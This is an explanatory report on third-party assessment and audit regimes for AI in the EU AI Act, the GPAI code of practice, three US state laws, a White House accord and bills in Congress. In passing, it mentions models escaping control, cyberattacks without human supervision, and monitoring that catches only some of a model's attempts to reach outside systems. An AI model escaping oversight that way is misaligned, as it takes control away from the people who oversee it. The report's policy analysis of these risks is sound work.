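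The delay is inconvenient for companies, but critics' deeper objection is that unelected standards committees may have to choose between the interests of different groups. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately kept the requirements for high-risk systems abstract, to be made specific through standards. Industry experts traditionally draft such standards. For a hiring tool, they might have to decide which measure of fairness to use and how large a gap between men and women is too large. Chouldechova's proof shows that such choices can put one group's interests against another's.

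The public also has trouble following the committee's work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, announced that she had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in March 2024, in a case about toy safety and other standards, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public had an overriding interest in seeing the ones at issue.

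Supporters reply that elected legislators set the requirements and the committee only works out how to meet them. The standards are voluntary, so a company can show compliance in another way. The Commission can refuse to list a poor standard or list it with a restriction, and if standards neglect fundamental rights, the Act allows it to write common specifications instead. Industry also doesn't write the standards alone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

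The reply is correct about the law but makes the standards sound more optional than they are. A biometrics company that ignores them has to hire a notified body, and any other company loses the presumption of conformity. Most companies will follow the standards if they can. The committee could avoid the worst of the problem by requiring companies to measure bias in several ways, publish the results and justify their choices, without setting an acceptable gap. Legislators or courts could then decide how large a gap is acceptable. The standards would then be less useful to companies that want a clear number.

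### Where things stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, no company had yet been required to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The omnibus postponed the deadline for the listed uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that the standards were late and member states were slow to prepare.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and obligations for general-purpose models |
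| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring and biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The new dates do not apply to every system. If the company sells its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore use an older face-recognition system for more than two and a half years after the rules start to apply to new ones.

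It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated for AI, as neither the omnibus nor the Parliament's timeline gives a number. The European Commission cited delays in designating these bodies when it proposed the omnibus. The EU did not adopt the list of codes that defines what each body may assess until July 2026. To assess the stadium system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. A separate code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

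A notified body that already assesses medical devices may check the AI in them before it is designated under the AI Act, provided that its earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. This should prevent a bottleneck in medicine, but it does not help with biometrics, which has no existing notified bodies.

### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. They need no conformity assessment or CE mark, and no notified body examines them. Their providers have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, including through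 red teaming, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act itself lets the provider do this testing internally.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and good information security. The company must give them enough access, time and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission.

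The code has two exceptions to outside evaluation. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already met the code's conditions. This spares companies a full evaluation for every small update, but the company makes the initial comparison itself. The second applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may be realistic because there are so few qualified assessors, but a company offering unattractive terms could also search, find nobody and still comply.

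After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to their models to look for risks that earlier tests missed. A similar exception applies to models no riskier than an earlier one. The code also requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company, one of which is assuring that the rest of the work is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this.

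These evaluations are not certification, because the code lets each company define acceptable risk and so sets no common pass mark. The evaluators need no accreditation and do not decide whether the model may go on sale. They report their findings, which the company uses in its own decision, and the company describes the evaluation in a report to the AI Office. The legal benefit is also smaller, because although a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, the omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards could give one, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

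A company that refuses to sign the code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, still has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model.

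If the hiring company builds its program on another developer's general-purpose model, the program still needs its own conformity assessment. The model's developer must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the hiring company needs. The hiring company can then test how the model ranks applicants, but it makes the final judgement on whether its own product conforms.

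## What have American states and the White House adopted?

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring outside assessment of the most capable AI models. Connecticut, California and Illinois each passed a law on outside assessors that year, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors. Several of these measures are based partly on an older proposal to create a market in regulation.

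### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. They therefore proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete for clients. Every company the law covers would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one. The government would oversee the regulators, which would work out how to check their clients.

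Suppose a government limits delivery drones to injuring one person per million flights. One private regulator might inspect the flight software before each release, while another might track every drone and ground any that behaves oddly. Drone companies would look for the cheapest regulator that keeps them within the limit, which gives each regulator a reason to invent better checks. If one regulator's clients injured two people per million flights, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence.

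The main objection is that private regulators might compete by being lenient, since many clients would prefer an easy check to a good one. The auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent leniency by monitoring results and revoking licences.

Judging regulators by their clients' safety records works better for common harms than for rare ones. In 50 million drone flights, a careful regulator's clients would injure about 50 people and a lenient one's about 100, a gap too large to be chance. But if lenient checking raised the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the lenient regulator would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. For harms like this, the government has to examine how regulators check their clients, for instance by repeating a random sample of the checks.

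How the government rewards private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this and warned against rewarding regulators only when they catch an unsafe company. Companies would learn how hard the regulators look and adjust their behaviour to match, which would discourage regulators from improving their methods. They recommended rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found, though this still requires someone to discover what they missed.

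No American measure includes the whole design. Connecticut will approve verifiers and judge them partly by results, but developers do not have to use them. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not license auditors.

| | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Developers that volunteer | Developers of AI systems and models | Large frontier developers | Six companies |
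| Assessor | One of at most five state-approved verifiers | A state-certified verifier | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor the company hires |
| Criteria | Risk limits that the verifier proposes and the state accepts | State law, under standards still to be written | The law's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who sees the findings | The state, through data and yearly reports | Depends on procedures still to be written | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
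| Legal protection for passing | Usable as evidence in some private lawsuits | None mentioned in summaries of the final law | None | None |
| Start | July 2027 | Verifiers certified by January 2028 | January 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot programme for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check AI models against standards for preventing harm. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the programme from July 2027 to June 2030 and may approve up to five verifiers.

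Under the law, each applicant to become a verifier must name the risks it intends to check, propose what level of risk is acceptable, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. The department then signs an agreement with each verifier that fixes the scope and the minimum standards. This gives verifiers a larger role than Fathom, an advocacy group that supports such schemes, suggests when it describes the scheme as a voluntary framework in which verifiers check products against safety standards set by the state.

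For example, a verifier that checks chatbots answering questions about medicines might propose a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000, a method for sampling real conversations, and a yearly repeat of the test. By the rule for failure-free trials, it would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous one to support that limit with 95% confidence. A rival could propose a limit of one in 1,000, which would need only about 3,000 answers and be much easier to sell to developers. Verifiers could therefore begin competing to be lenient when they define acceptable risk, before anyone tests a model, and the department would have to stop them by rejecting the weaker proposal.

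The department can later suspend or remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading, or that turns out not to be independent. It can also act when a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, if the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. These powers are close to what Clark and Hadfield wanted. The law does not regulate who pays the verifier or limit how developers choose one, although it requires applicants to have policies for avoiding conflicts of interest.

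If the developer materially changes a model's training data, setting or intended use, the verifier must reassess the model and suspend the verification if necessary. The verifier shares data with the department and reports to it every year. Developers must take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", but the law does not require anyone to publish the verifier's findings.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. In that time, it has to select verifiers and negotiate agreements, and developers have to apply and pass. The evaluation could show whether companies want verification and whether the state can supervise it, but it will probably come too early to show whether verified models cause less harm.

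### California's SB 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became chapter 179 of that year's laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

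LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill, in which private bodies would certify AI systems and a legal presumption could protect the developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. By January 2026, the bill had changed considerably and would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Fathom had proposed the legislation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the commission would have written minimum standards covering compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded it.

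The law's final title no longer mentions a commission. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. When the bill passed, Stan reported that the agency must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028. The verifiers will assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

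A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. An organisation such as METR would presumably have to register before auditing a developer in California. This requirement is stricter than ordinary accreditation, which is optional. It should keep out unqualified auditors, but it could also shrink a small pool of experts if registration is slow or expensive.

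SB 813 and AB 1405 mostly regulate the assessors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified on the California bills, mentions no requirement that developers hire a verifier and no legal benefit for those that do. Much of the bills' effect therefore depends on the standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. The working groups will have to resolve some of these problems or write standards about procedures instead.

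Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. Its legislature told a joint commission on technology to recommend how the state could license verifiers, and a bill may follow in early 2027.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

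The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit only for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the one above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A well-funded start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue would be exempt.

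From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from control. The framework must explain how the developer recognises dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house.

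An auditor then checks every year whether the developer has complied. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely chooses the rules it is audited against. If it promises to restrict any model that raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by 50 percentage points, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests and respected that limit. But if the developer released a model that raised the chance by 40 points without restrictions, the auditor could still report full compliance. The law requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards, but it sets no limit of its own.

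The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law does not define the term, so it is unclear whether someone who consulted for the developer last year could audit it this year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for auditing frontier AI that were both accepted and sufficiently detailed. Until such criteria exist, auditors will have to borrow from accounting and computer security.

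The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, a right METR lacked when it investigated OpenAI. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on site, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits may be tolerable for a policy document, but they would be a serious obstacle with evidence like METR's, which no small team could have read without software.

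The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It may give state officials a redacted version even when they ask for the report, so they may have trouble judging whether it removed too much.

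A bad report carries no penalty by itself, but a developer that breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement about it or skips the audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. They are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so embarrassment and lost customers may deter it more. A good report gives the developer no protection in court, because the law leaves every duty and remedy under other laws in place.

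Illinois imposes some duties before the audits begin. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

### Should passing protect a developer in court?

The early California bill, the Connecticut pilot and the Illinois law differ in the legal benefit a developer gets for passing an independent assessment. The California bill would create a legal presumption in the developer's favour, which an injured person would have to overcome. In Connecticut, the developer can show the court its verification, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The Illinois law gives the developer no legal benefit for passing.

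The argument for protection is that a voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join. Malta's scheme offered only a mark, and nobody had applied by 2021. Developers also have reason to fear that a jury will judge their precautions with hindsight after an accident that careful experts did not foresee. If an expert body had approved those precautions in advance, developers could plan around a known standard.

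Opponents answer that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful, and that protecting them from lawsuits weakens that reason. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its victims $5 million, and a precaution costing $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. If the developer always has to compensate the victims, the precaution saves the developer an average of $75,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If a certificate halves the victims' chance of winning, the precaution saves only $37,500, and the developer has a financial reason not to take it.

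Supporters can correctly reply that a good verifier would refuse the certificate until the developer took the precaution, but this means the safety of the protection depends on how strict verifiers are. Protection also makes a lenient verifier more attractive, because the certificate it sells is worth more. Even with strict verifiers, some accidents will happen, and the people hurt would find it harder to get compensation.

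Under Connecticut's compromise, a developer can use its verification in court only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. If a patient took a lethal dose on the advice of the medicines chatbot, the developer could show the court that the chatbot had passed the test for dangerous answers. It could not use the verification against a patient whose records had leaked. The law bars the evidence altogether in cases brought by the state's attorney general. It also withdraws the benefit from developers that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make corrections that the verifier required.

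An earlier Connecticut draft went further. It included a separate programme that would have given companies that followed approved guidelines some protection from the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws and a chance to correct violations, according to a bill summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

While the methods are still immature, treating verification as evidence seems better than a presumption. The injured person can argue in court that the verifier tested too little or set too low a standard, and a presumption could discourage that scrutiny. But developers may find the reward too small to seek verification, and the pilot should show whether they do.

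### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt the term. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

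The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- *Internal controls* monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
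- *An internal team* checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- *An external auditor or evaluator* independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The phrase "as intended" limits the third commitment because the company decides what it intends. If its monitoring software is supposed to flag 80% of a model's attempts to reach outside systems, and it does, the auditor can report that the control works. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether missing one attempt in five is acceptable.

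The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told Scribner, Mills and Curi that it was a "statement of principles" (*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

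Trump then appointed four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry form its own regulatory body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could supply the criteria that auditors lack, but it would also let the companies under audit write those criteria.

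### Deadlines and auditors

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) includes these dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
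| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The order of the deadlines is awkward for auditors, because a company must hire one by the end of December but has until the end of January to adopt the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An auditor who starts promptly might improve the standards by commenting on drafts, but would then be judging standards it had helped to shape. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before the auditor had found anything. The board committee may well hold its first meeting without an external report to discuss.

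The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who pointed this out in November, runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications. Without these definitions, two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Under the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, a few weeks spent assessing one model at the lowest level would satisfy the commitment as well as several years with full access. The board committee receives the auditor's report, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show it to the government or the public.

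Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, submit their work to outside review, and state what they did not examine. A company could write these requirements into its contract with the assessor without waiting for a law.

OpenAI says its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors count towards the accord. The White House's list of commitments gives dates but does not name an auditor for any of the six.

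One argument for the accord is that it commits six powerful companies to outside scrutiny within three months, while the Illinois audits will not start until 2028. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the companies' recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before.

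The accord may be most useful for making a broken promise visible, because anybody can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor, and who it is. A company that hires a weak auditor on a narrow contract will be much harder to criticise, since outsiders may never see the contract or the findings.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

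Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no federal threshold for passing or failing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This approval would be a licence, and an evaluation could determine whether the developer gets it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most specific about who would do the evaluating. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would not choose or pay these evaluators as clients, so they would avoid the usual pressure on private auditors, but the FAA's record with Boeing shows that public officials can also give way to a company. The government would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. On liability, the draft takes the opposite approach to California's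 early bill and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency accepts it as equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent third-party audits at least as strict as the state's. If Congress chose government evaluators, Illinois would have to decide whether their work counts as such an audit.
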